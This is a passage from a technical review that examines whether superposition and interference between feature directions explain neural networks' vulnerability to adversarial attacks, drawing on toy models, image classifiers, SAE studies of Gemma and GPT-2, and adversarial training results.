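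The replication also casts doubt on whether two dimensions are too few for ten classes. Second Look Research retrained 80 ViTs, and the 20 that repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment had clean accuracies close to the published ones, from 54.0 per cent at two dimensions to 89.9 at ten. When it trained another set on attacked images, clean accuracy at two dimensions rose to 78.4 per cent. Second Look Research describes the ordinary two-dimensional network as starved of capacity and suggests that the attacked images acted as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting its training data in unhelpful ways. But since a layer of the same width reached 78 per cent, and over 94 per cent in a ResNet, much of the lost accuracy must come from how the network learned rather than from a hard limit on what two dimensions can hold. The release reports clean accuracies but not profile correlations,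 so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main image result.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained classifiers without an artificially narrow layer and found that superposition still appeared under ordinary weight decay. The overlap between class vectors is therefore not just a product of the narrow layer. This fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that weight decay encourages related features to overlap even when there is room to separate them. But superposition in an ordinary network does not show that interference causes its errors, particularly since accuracy under attack was almost the same with and without the narrow layer.

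### Shared geometry in image classifiers

Separately trained image networks also tended to develop similar arrangements. In the 2025 version, classes such as cat and dog ended up close together across networks, and attacks transferred more often as the final layer narrowed. Stevinson and colleagues explain that fewer dimensions leave fewer workable arrangements, so networks are more likely to reach the same one.

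The similarity seems to come from shared mistakes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 confuse the same pairs of classes and place those classes near each other. When Stevinson and colleagues instead started from a ViT pretrained on about 14 million other images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its ten class vectors were about equally far apart, and their order varied from one starting point to the next.

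If the geometric account is right and attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement of class vectors, attacks should transfer less well between these more accurate networks. If transfer remained high, something else would have to cause it, perhaps features that the networks share in earlier layers. The features that an attacker changes, such as edges, textures and parts of objects, come before the network's ten class outputs.

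### Errors without superposition

In the 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues support their view that superposition is "sufficient but not necessary" with a network that has no superposition but is still easy to attack. The network adds two whole numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number P, and outputs the remainder. Each number enters as a list of P entries, with a single 1 and the rest 0.

The trained network turns a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them with the formula for the cosine of a sum, and picks the answer at which the resulting waves reinforce each other. The directions for these sines and cosines are perpendicular, so they do not interfere through overlap. The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

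PGD can still make the network fail by slightly changing many entries in the list for a. The input then contains one large entry and many small ones, a combination that never occurs in training. The encoder adds up their contributions, which shifts the sines and cosines away from their values for a, and this shift carries through to the answer. For the sum 0 + 0, PGD needed a change of size 0.17. Stevinson and colleagues built an attack of size 0.22 without gradients, by adding waves at the network's own frequencies. An attack on a single entry needed a change of size 0.97. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies.

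An unfamiliar combination of inputs can cause errors even when the network's features are perpendicular. This failure closely resembles one caused by interference, because the changes are small, spread over many inputs and predictable from the network's internal structure. Only the overlaps between features distinguish the two cases. Stevinson and colleagues add that superposition in an earlier layer could cause the same failure by passing slightly wrong values to a later calculation whose own features do not overlap.

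## Inputs built from unusual combinations of whole features

The attacks described so far test only the small-nudge form of the claim. Wilkinson and Anley carried out the most direct test of the whole-feature form, but their study is preliminary. NCC Group gave them 16 days of research time, and the published text still contains notes about graphs and labels to be added. The text is undated but cites work from 2025, so it dates from 2025 or later.

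### A 3 and a 0 read as a 5

Wilkinson and Anley trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its first layer turns the pixels into 128 features, each a weighted sum of pixels followed by a ReLU. The network splits into two branches. The standard branch passes the features straight to a final layer, which scores the ten digits. The squeezed branch first compresses the features into two dimensions and rebuilds them, as in the toy reconstruction model, then passes them to the same final layer.

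Training rewarded correct answers from both branches and slightly penalised feature activity to encourage sparsity. It did not reward accurate reconstruction, so the squeezed branch could arrange the features however best served classification. On test images, the standard branch was 95.81 per cent accurate and the squeezed branch 94.34 per cent, so compression only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary digits.

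Nearly 40 of the 128 features were active on at least one of 64 test images, and most of these responded mainly to one digit. In the two-dimensional layer, the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. The sum of a feature for 3 and a feature for 0 should therefore point towards 5, so the network should wrongly answer 5 when an input combines them.

To test this prediction, Wilkinson and Anley chose one feature for each of the two digits. Because each feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its weights form the image that activates it most. They added the two images and gave the result to the network. Before compression, the two chosen features were the most active. After reconstruction, four features for 5 were active as well. The squeezed branch classified the image as a 5 with a high score, while the standard branch ranked 3 first but gave no digit a high score.

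They then drew a combined 3 and 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. The drawing activated one feature for 0, two for 3 and no others. The squeezed branch again rebuilt the four features for 5 and output 5, while the standard branch scored 3 highest. In the two-dimensional layer, the vector for the drawing was about a fifth as long as the vector for the first image, and the two pointed about 21 degrees apart. The error persisted despite this considerable change in the activations, which supports Wilkinson and Anley's view that such inputs do not need exact pixel values.

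The two branches receive the same features and use the same final layer, so the false features for 5 must arise during compression and reconstruction. No features for 5 were active before compression, which also rules out the simpler explanation that the drawing happens to look like a 5.

### The limits of a two-dimensional test

Two dimensions is an extreme case. In a plane, the sum of two vectors points somewhere between them, unless they are exactly opposite, and with ten digits in the plane, another digit often lies in that direction. If the digits were evenly spaced around a circle, 30 of the 45 possible pairs would have at least one other digit between them, and the five opposite pairs would cancel out. In a wider layer, the sum of two digits' features can point in a direction that no third digit uses.

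The plane also represents a 3 plus a 0 in much the same way as a 5, so even a better readout could hardly tell them apart. The pentagon has the same problem. If the layer were wider, later layers might still be able to correct the error.

The evidence is also limited to two images of one pair of digits, and Wilkinson and Anley give no success rate. Testing all 45 pairs with many drawings would show how often the predicted digit appears, and repeating the test with wider layers would show how quickly the effect fades.

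A 3 drawn over a 0 also has no correct class. The answer 5 is clearly poor, but neither 3 nor 0 would be fully right, so these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The standard branch's low scores for the first image suggest that the image was unusual for that branch too. The appearance of the false features is therefore better evidence of interference than the network's answer, because it does not depend on which class is correct.

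Wilkinson and Anley also give a general condition for a successful attack. They define the total interference on a target feature t as

I_t = Σ |a_i (v_i · v_t)| / ||v_t||, summing over every i other than t

and require it to exceed the largest feature activation. The absolute values are a mistake, because they count negative interference as if it raised the readout. Two features of strength 1 with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 give a total of 1 in this formula, although their contributions to the readout cancel.

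Such cancellation also occurs in trained networks. In the text network of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the twelve months form a circle, so their interference on "Christmas" cancels when all twelve are present. The formula would count every month's contribution as harmful. This does not affect the digit experiment, because its features were chosen to interfere in the same direction, but the formula would overstate the number of dangerous combinations in a larger network.

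### The estimate for a language model

Wilkinson and Anley next asked whether wider layers leave enough overlap for such errors. They trained toy reconstruction models with up to about 1,000 dimensions, in which each feature was active 5 per cent of the time. For each feature, they measured how far its angle with the neighbour that overlapped it most fell short of 90 degrees. The average shortfall levelled off at about 8 degrees as the layers widened, then rose to about 12 degrees between 256 and 512 dimensions. They have no convincing explanation for the rise.

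These angles correspond to overlaps of about 0.14 and 0.21. Even at 0.21, it would take at least five other features at full strength to imitate one feature at full strength. It would usually take more, because 0.21 is the average overlap with a feature's closest neighbour, and other features overlap with it less.

For a real language model, Wilkinson and Anley used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. In one layer-20 SAE with about 65,000 learned directions, they ranked each direction's neighbours by overlap. On average, the closest neighbour had an overlap of 0.49 and the 27th closest had an overlap of 0.25. Four overlaps of at least 0.25 add up to at least 1, which is the readout when the feature itself is present. Wilkinson and Anley infer that any four of a feature's 27 closest neighbours could imitate it.

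The arithmetic works for a feature with exactly average overlaps if its four neighbours are each as active as the feature itself would be. But individual features may differ greatly from the average. If the 27th overlap were 0.40 for half the features and 0.10 for the rest, the average would still be 0.25, yet some sets of four neighbours would fall well short for the features at 0.10.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for SAEs, measures superposition in nearly the same way, by averaging each feature's largest absolute overlap. The overlaps between Gemma Scope directions are much larger than crowding alone would produce, so something other than chance must have brought them together. Among 65,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of the smallest Gemma 2 model, a direction's closest neighbour would have an overlap of about 0.09 and its 27th closest about 0.07.

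The overlaps may reflect shared meaning. Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge that they did not separate overlaps between related features from overlaps between unrelated ones. If the closest neighbours of "Christmas" include "December" and "snow", it is not unusual for a text to activate several of them together, and a raised readout for "Christmas" might be a reasonable guess. The whole-feature form depends on overlaps between features that rarely occur together, and the averages of 0.49 and 0.25 do not show how large those are.

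### Whether the SAE's directions are the model's own

The SAE may also have created some of the overlap itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied SAEs whose L0, the average number of active entries per input, is too low. They built data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, the learned directions became mixtures of correlated features, even though training had started from the correct solution.

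Mixing features lowers the reconstruction error of an SAE that can use too few entries per input. If two features often occur together, an entry for one can include part of the other, which reconstructs some of it without a second entry. In a larger test with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to an L0 of 5. The mixed directions had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true feature directions. Training therefore favours the wrong directions, which can overlap even when the features do not.

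The same problem probably affects the Gemma Scope estimate. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the average overlap between directions rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were best at identifying known concepts at about the same L0. The SAE that Wilkinson and Anley used has an average L0 of only 20.

This comparison cannot show how much of the 0.49 is an artefact, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined layers 5 and 12 and averaged the overlaps over all pairs instead of looking at each feature's closest neighbours. Repeating the estimate with SAEs of higher L0 at layer 20 would be a simple check.

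Even accurate directions would not show how the model reads its features. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which entries are active, and a decoder, whose directions rebuild the activations. The Gemma Scope estimate uses only the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that ordinary training alone can make decoder directions differ greatly from what the encoder does. One could test this by adding four overlapping decoder directions and checking whether the encoder marks the fifth feature as active. The language model's later layers may use readout directions that differ from both the encoder's and the decoder's, including ones that avoid a feature's common neighbours.

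The estimate also leaves out thresholds, which could raise or lower the number of neighbours needed. If a later layer responds to a feature at half strength, two neighbours with overlaps of 0.25 might be enough. If activity in those neighbours lowers the layer's response to the feature, four might be too few. The other features active on the same input will also raise or lower the total.

Finally, an attacker would need a text that activates the chosen features together. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each position in the text has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. The chosen features would all have to be active at the same position and layer, which may be impossible for some sets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a single token having to represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.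 Wilkinson and Anley regard using attention to gather features at one position as an unsolved problem, and they did not test any text on Gemma.

### Interference measured inside language models

Researchers can study interference without sparse autoencoders by using a small language model. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer in which 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions. The direct connection from an input token to a possible next token is the dot product of their vectors. Because the tokens are known in advance, the researchers could check every direct connection against the training text.

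The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This large false signal between apparently unrelated tokens does little harm on ordinary text because other parts of the network outweigh it. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly continues "IN" with "E". When Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changed the model's predictions, the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful.

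Training can therefore leave large interference in place if other signals override it on familiar inputs, as the whole-feature form assumes. An unusual text might weaken those signals, but Turner and colleagues measured the effects on text like the training data, so they did not test whether this happens.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, intervened on features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They used SAEs to find pairs of features whose descriptions seemed unrelated but whose directions overlapped. Strengthening one feature inside the network made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. This remained true after they controlled for similarity in meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M.

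Part of this result follows from the readout equation, but the experiment also showed that the change reached the model's output. The interventions strengthened one feature at a time, by an amount chosen for its effect, so they did not test several features combined at their natural strengths. A second method of changing the activations had larger effects, but these hardly depended on overlap, so they are weaker evidence for interference.

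Changing only the input text had a weaker effect. Gong and colleagues also took text based on the small models' overlapping features and tested it on larger models. It worked better than random text for some kinds of feature, usually by a few percentage points, but had no clear benefit for others. Text chosen for weakly overlapping features sometimes worked just as well. Ordinary input therefore had some influence, but its effect was only loosely connected to the measured overlaps.

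It is harder to interpret why the two small models share many of these pairs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two toy models from different random starting points and found that the useful connections matched but the interference did not. If real interference behaved the same way, overlaps shared by separately trained language models would more likely reflect associations in the text. However, correlated data can also give separate networks the same interference, as it did in Stevinson and colleagues' classifiers.

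Gong and colleagues looked for hidden associations by having two language models judge 459,229 of the shared pairs, selected for high overlap and dissimilar descriptions. At least one judge found a plausible link in only 27.7 per cent of them. In a separate test, a judge compared 3,800 high-overlap pairs with pairs that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap, and chose the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64.3 per cent of the time. Overlap therefore reflects some relations that short descriptions miss, but many overlapping pairs have no obvious connection.

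### Reducing the overlap, and combining features

A stronger test is to change the overlap and see whether the interference changes too. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026). They retrained an SAE with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical word problems. All information then had to pass through the SAE, so its features were the ones the model used.

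They also derived a limit on the side effects of changing one feature. If the change has size δ and f_j is the direction of feature j, the additional error is at most proportional to

δ² Σ (f_k · f_j)², summing over every k other than j

Reducing the overlaps lowers this limit, although the actual error may already be well below it.

Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another and checked whether the new name appeared in the answer. Over 3,960 trials, the new name appeared about 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

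The results for side effects were less consistent. The share of the original wording that survived the change was 76.3 per cent without a penalty, 74.6 and 73.0 per cent with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3 per cent with the strongest. The names are also related to one another, and the penalty may have improved the features in ways other than reducing overlap. Miller and colleagues suggest that less overlap might make models harder to attack, but they did not test this.

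Unlike these interventions, the one in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) combines several whole features in an unfamiliar way. The researchers took GPT-2 small's activations on real text, found the active SAE entries, and replaced each one with another that was active about as often. They kept the number of entries and their strengths the same, so only the choice of features changed.

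Giglemiani and colleagues then disturbed both the real activations and the artificial combinations, and measured the effect on the final layer. The real activations could be disturbed more before the final layer changed noticeably, even though the artificial combinations contained an ordinary number of features. When the researchers also matched some of the overlaps between the active entries, the artificial combinations became more stable, but still less so than real activations.

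This suggests that the model's protection against noise depends on which features are active together, as the whole-feature form predicts. It could also mean that the SAE entries are poor building blocks, although Giglemiani and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstruction errors contributed little. They did not check whether any absent feature became active. They also created the combinations by changing the activations directly, so it is unknown whether any text would produce them.

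## Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, adversarial training should reduce or rearrange that interference. In this method, inputs are altered during training to cause errors in the network, which is then trained to give the correct outputs for them. This reduced superposition in toy models, but in larger networks the results vary with the task, the layer and the way researchers estimate superposition.

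### Average and worst-case interference

In the example of two opposed features in one dimension, if both features are rare, sharing the dimension gives a much smaller average error than dropping one of them, so minimising the average error favours superposition. But when both features are present, the network that shares gets both wrong, an error of 2, while the network that dropped one never has an error above 1. Minimising the largest error therefore favours giving up superposition.

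Gorton and Lewis describe the two kinds of training in similar terms. If I(x, y; θ) is the interference in a network with weights θ on an input x with correct answer y, ordinary training roughly solves

min over θ of E[I(x, y; θ)], averaged over the training data

while adversarial training roughly solves

min over θ of the largest E[I(x, y; θ)] on any out-of-distribution data

They offer this as intuition, not a derivation, and the second formula overstates what adversarial training does. The attacks in training are small changes to ordinary inputs, so the network never has to handle rare combinations of fully active features. The prediction about adversarial training therefore follows from the small-nudge form of the claim, but it follows from the whole-feature form only if protection against small changes extends to large ones.

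A network can reduce worst-case interference by representing fewer features or by arranging them differently, but the lower limit on average overlap restricts how much rearrangement can help. In Shi and colleagues' version of this limit, the squared overlaps between 100 unit vectors in 20 dimensions sum to at least 400 over all ordered pairs. Dropping 30 features lowers this minimum to 175. If all 100 are kept and the total is already at its minimum, rearranging them can only move overlap from some pairs to others. Rearrangement also cannot bring the average squared length of the rows of W^T W below the number of features per dimension. A row's length determines how far an attack can move that readout while the ReLU lets the change through. A better arrangement must therefore help mainly through the ReLU and the biases, as opposed pairs seem to do.

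### Toy networks trained on attacks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training. To save computation, they trained each network on the best attack against one randomly chosen feature instead of the most harmful attack overall. Superposition decreased, but it disappeared only when the attacks reached 80 per cent of the input norm, which they considered unreasonably large. In the sparsest networks that Gorton and Lewis later trained, 80 per cent of the average norm would be about 1.4, and a change of size 1 is enough to switch an absent feature fully on. Attacks of that size can change which features are present, so the original input is no longer clearly the correct output. Elhage and colleagues suggested that stronger attacks might work better, but did not test this.

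Gorton and Lewis trained on their much smaller one-step attacks. They gave clean and attacked inputs equal weight and trained for 150,000 steps at each of their 30 feature densities. At a given density, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the ordinary networks. In one pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much off-diagonal interference on average.

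That difference does not show that the remaining features became safer. If a network drops 29 of its 100 features, half of the off-diagonal entries of W^T W become zero, and the average halves even if no other overlap changes. Features per dimension is also ambiguous, because it falls both when a network drops features and when it only shortens their directions.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial training reorganised the geometry of the features to block attacks that exploit interference. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the graphs of feature overlaps looked very similar in ordinary and robust networks trained at the same density. If the arrangement hardly changed, most of the effect must come from having fewer or weaker features.

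However, many of the robust networks were harder to attack than ordinary networks with the same number of features per dimension. A safer pattern of overlaps could explain this, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, but so could changes in the biases. Gradient masking is another possibility, because they trained and tested the networks with the same one-step attack. Testing the robust networks with the attack calculated from W^T W would help rule out gradient masking.

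### Which features robust networks drop

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the toy experiment at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90 and counted the features whose directions had almost vanished. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features at every level. Elimadi chose this range because the difference was consistent there. At sparsities of 0.7 and below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept them all.

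Elimadi also reports that dropped features had more harmful overlaps than those the network kept, whose overlaps with all other features added up to nearly −1. This evidence is weak. A dropped feature has a direction shorter than 0.01, and Elimadi scaled all directions to length one before computing the overlaps, so the result for dropped features may be little more than amplified noise. Elimadi interprets a total of −1 as a sign of opposed pairs, but the total is −1 whenever directions of length one sum to zero, as they do in the pentagon.

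In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to imitate robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to imitate non-robust ones. Non-robust features are patterns that help a network predict the answer on ordinary data but that a small attack can alter. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, whereas the ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

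This outcome could occur without interference. Dropping a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a strong one. The attacker's budget, a tenth of the average input norm, is at least 0.9 on these data, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attacker can therefore erase or invent weak features, so adversarial training could also lead a network with a separate dimension for every feature to ignore them. The robust networks still represented 30 features in 20 dimensions, so they still used superposition.

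Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards fragile features, leaving fewer to represent. If this is right, reduced superposition may be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. The toy results confirm a prediction of the interference account, but they do not show that the fall in superposition made the networks robust.

### Reconstruction error in larger networks

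For larger networks, Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using the reconstruction error of SAEs. They took published ResNet-18 classifiers that had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs with attacks of size 0 (ordinary training), 1, 3 or 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the networks' four main stages, including top-k SAEs limited to 8, 16 or 32 active entries. At each limit, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

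Gorton and Lewis give three reasons why more superposition should increase the SAE's error: the SAE has more features to learn, more of them are active on each input, and their directions are easier to confuse. They can think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error, and argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for a surprising prediction even if someone later finds one.

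Gorton and Lewis describe the networks as ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the reported widths are wrong or the networks were not ResNet-18s. The comparison between attack sizes would still hold if all the networks had the same architecture, but the size of the SAEs is uncertain. With eight entries per dimension, the SAE for the last stage would have 4,096 entries for a ResNet-18 and 16,384 for a ResNet-50.

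A more serious problem is that reconstruction error depends on how many features are active, whether or not they overlap. Suppose a network represents all its features at right angles, and 20 equally strong features are active on each input. An SAE that has learned these features exactly but can use only eight per input leaves 60 per cent of the squared activation unexplained. If adversarial training reduces the number of active features to ten, an SAE with the same limit leaves only 20 per cent unexplained, although neither network has any superposition.

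The error can also fall because the activations vary in fewer directions. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation they explain. If the first few explain most of it, a few SAE entries can reconstruct the activations well. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in overall scale but not necessarily differences in how the variation is spread across directions.

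Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured both SAE error and this pattern in GPT-2 small. Elimadi continued training the published model on a billion tokens of text, with and without attacks on the token embeddings. In the main comparison, attacks raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. An SAE using 32 entries on average had an error 2.65 per cent lower on the robust model than on the ordinary model.

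Across the seven trained models, the variation explained by successive principal components also fell faster as robustness increased. Elimadi takes this as evidence that the robust models' activations are simpler by a measure that doesn't depend on an SAE. But such a change can lower SAE error without changing the overlaps between features, so it also provides the alternative explanation that Gorton and Lewis could not find.

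Elimadi also counted the SAE features active at the relevant words in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The robust model used 1,196 features, 26 per cent fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612, although both solved the task more than 99 per cent of the time. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.44. This drop would fit the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that robust networks represent fewer features and perform worse, but it might also have come from giving ordinary text only half the weight in training.

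### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues obtained a different result with another measure based on SAEs. For each SAE entry i, they add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives its share p_i. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the network uses the entries, and its exponential is the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

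If four entries are used equally, F = 4. If one entry has 97 per cent of the activation and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is 1.18. Their measure of superposition, ψ, is F divided by the number of neurons, N. A value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons. They tested the measure on 100 toy reconstruction models that compressed 20 features into five dimensions. The values computed from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights.

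They then trained image classifiers with PGD attacks, varying the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The small networks learned to sort handwritten digits or items of clothing into two to ten classes. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, it generally reduced the number, by up to 60 per cent. The clothing images, which are harder to classify, shifted the results towards reduction.

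Network size had the opposite effect. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight neurons or filters lost effective features on every task, while the widest, with 512 neurons or 64 filters, gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its usual width, the late layers no longer gained effective features.

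They call these two patterns scarcity and abundance. A network with scarce capacity loses features as it becomes robust, while one with capacity to spare adds features that help it resist attacks. This account does not fit every result. With three classes, weak attacks in training often increased the number of effective features, while stronger attacks reduced it below the original level. Some networks trained on two classes also had fewer effective features than those trained on three.

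Bereska and colleagues report a fourfold gain in ψ, the number of effective features per neuron, in ResNet-18 relative to ordinary training. Their SAEs had four entries per neuron, and the number of effective features cannot exceed the number of entries, so ψ cannot exceed 4. A layer whose ψ quadrupled must therefore have had a ψ of 1 or below with ordinary training, which by their measure means no superposition. Such a layer may have had no superposition after adversarial training either. If its ψ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, it would still have room to represent every effective feature at right angles.

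### Why the ResNet-18 results differ

The studies by Gorton and Lewis and by Bereska and colleagues differ in more than their conclusions.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Measure | SAE error with a fixed number of entries | Effective features per neuron |
| SAE entries per dimension | 8 | 4 |
| Early layers after adversarial training | Lower error | Up to 50% fewer effective features |
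| Late layers after adversarial training | Lower error | Up to 4 times as many effective features |

Both results suggest less superposition in the early layers. The late-layer results may differ because of the task, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and could put a ResNet-18 in the scarcity regime. If so, both studies could be right about their own networks.

The two measures can also give opposite results for the same pair of networks. Suppose an ordinary network has 40 perpendicular features, with 20 active on each input, and adversarial training gives it 100 perpendicular features, with ten active on each input. If the features are equally strong and equally common, the number of effective features rises from 40 to 100, while the error of an SAE limited to eight entries falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Superposition would increase by Bereska and colleagues' measure and decrease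 by Gorton and Lewis's, although no features overlap in either network.

Neither measure uses the overlaps between feature directions, so neither measures interference. The entropy of the shares doesn't change if the features move into a safer or more dangerous arrangement with the same activations. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure for comparisons, not as a literal count of features, and note that it depends on the quality of the SAE.

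Both measures may partly reflect how many dimensions the activations occupy. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, a study of which training images make classifiers more robust, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) examined the 512-dimensional layer just before the output of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Explaining 95 per cent of the variation took 12 principal components after ordinary training and 143 after adversarial training. The gain in effective features that Bereska and colleagues found in the late layers could therefore come from the network spreading its activations over more dimensions.

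When calculating superposition, dividing the number of effective features by all 512 neurons understates how crowded a layer is if its activations occupy only 12 dimensions. If the effective features increased fourfold while the number of dimensions in use increased twelvefold, the number of features per dimension in use would fall to a third. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different networks and possibly different layers, but a layer can have more effective features and still be less crowded.

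In GPT-2 small, adversarial training concentrated the variation in fewer principal components, and SAE error fell. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the only other case where researchers measured the components, adversarial training spread the variation over more of them, and the late layers gained effective features. Measuring the principal components of the robust ImageNet networks would show whether they follow the same pattern. Applying both SAE measures to all three sets of networks would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the measure.

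### Fewer features or a safer arrangement

Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks would represent fewer features, but this does not strictly follow if rare feature combinations cause the errors. An error depends on the interference from a particular combination, and a network can reduce the worst interference without dropping any features. Borobia and colleagues' small networks did this when training penalised large errors more heavily.

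Vulnerability dips when features are arranged in opposed pairs, and the networks that Gorton and Lewis trained on attacks were unexpectedly robust. Both results suggest that vulnerability depends on more than the number of features, so even an accurate count would not capture these differences. The increases in superposition that Bereska and colleagues found therefore contradict the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition, but they do not rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability.

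This flexibility also makes the account harder to test. If finding fewer features counts as evidence for it, and finding more is taken as a sign of a safer arrangement, no result from adversarial training could count against it. A fair test requires stating in advance which overlaps should shrink. The small-nudge form predicts that adversarial training should weaken the overlaps that attacks exploited in the ordinary network, after allowing for the ReLUs and biases. If a network became robust while those overlaps kept their effect on later layers, that would be strong evidence against the account for that network. Stevinson and colleagues list the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry as a question for future work.

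The whole-feature form needs a separate test. In a toy model, researchers could compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks on combinations of fully active features that never occurred in training. Networks that drop features should falsely report those features less often, but would also miss them when they are present. If the adversarially trained network made fewer errors on the features that both networks represent, that would show that protection against small changes extends to rare combinations.

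### Changing superposition directly

The main weakness of these studies is that adversarial training changes robustness directly. Changing superposition in a real network and then measuring its robustness would avoid this. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with narrow final layers come closest, but narrowing a layer can also discard information. They also trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 without a narrow layer and raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the latent and input-space profiles of successful attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Attacks followed the overlaps between class vectors more closely as the activations occupied fewer dimensions. As with the narrow layers, some of the rise in correlation may be a direct effect of having fewer dimensions, and the correlation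 does not measure how easily attacks succeed.

Studies of other interventions have not linked them to adversarial attacks. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) links robustness to monosemantic features, which respond to a single concept, but it analyzes training data with wrong labels. Classifiers that were more robust to such data relied on features that responded mainly to one class. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into several more sparsely connected ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. The networks became more accurate and their neurons responded to fewer features, but random splits worked almost as well, and the study did not measure overlaps directly.

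Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, could provide another test. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks trained on a logic task. They suggest that the networks stored each feature redundantly in several neurons, which left room for fewer features. If having fewer features is enough to make a network robust, networks trained with dropout should resist attacks better than equally accurate networks trained without it. Bereska and colleagues did not attack these networks, and redundant storage might itself affect robustness. They also propose changing the architecture to limit superposition and then measuring robustness. The result would be clear only if the network kept the same width, features and accuracy while the overlaps changed. Shi and colleagues regard the effect of reducing overlap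 at fixed capacity as an open question.

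## Feature activity measured on attacked and out-of-distribution inputs

If interference causes a network's errors, then when the network fails, either too many features should be active or the active ones should form an unusual set. The number of active features rises under a strong attack, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to overlapping directions. Natural images of unfamiliar things may instead fail to activate familiar features.

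### Active features on attacked images

Gorton and Lewis counted active SAE features at five points in a ResNet-18, using 100,000 images per condition. They expected attacks to raise the count, because a feature falsely activated by interference can interfere with features in the next layer. They compared clean images with images attacked by PGD and by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value in a single step, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that increases the error.

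| Point in the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD as a multiple of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

In September 2025 Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The increase under PGD is still large, and it grows with depth, as they predicted.

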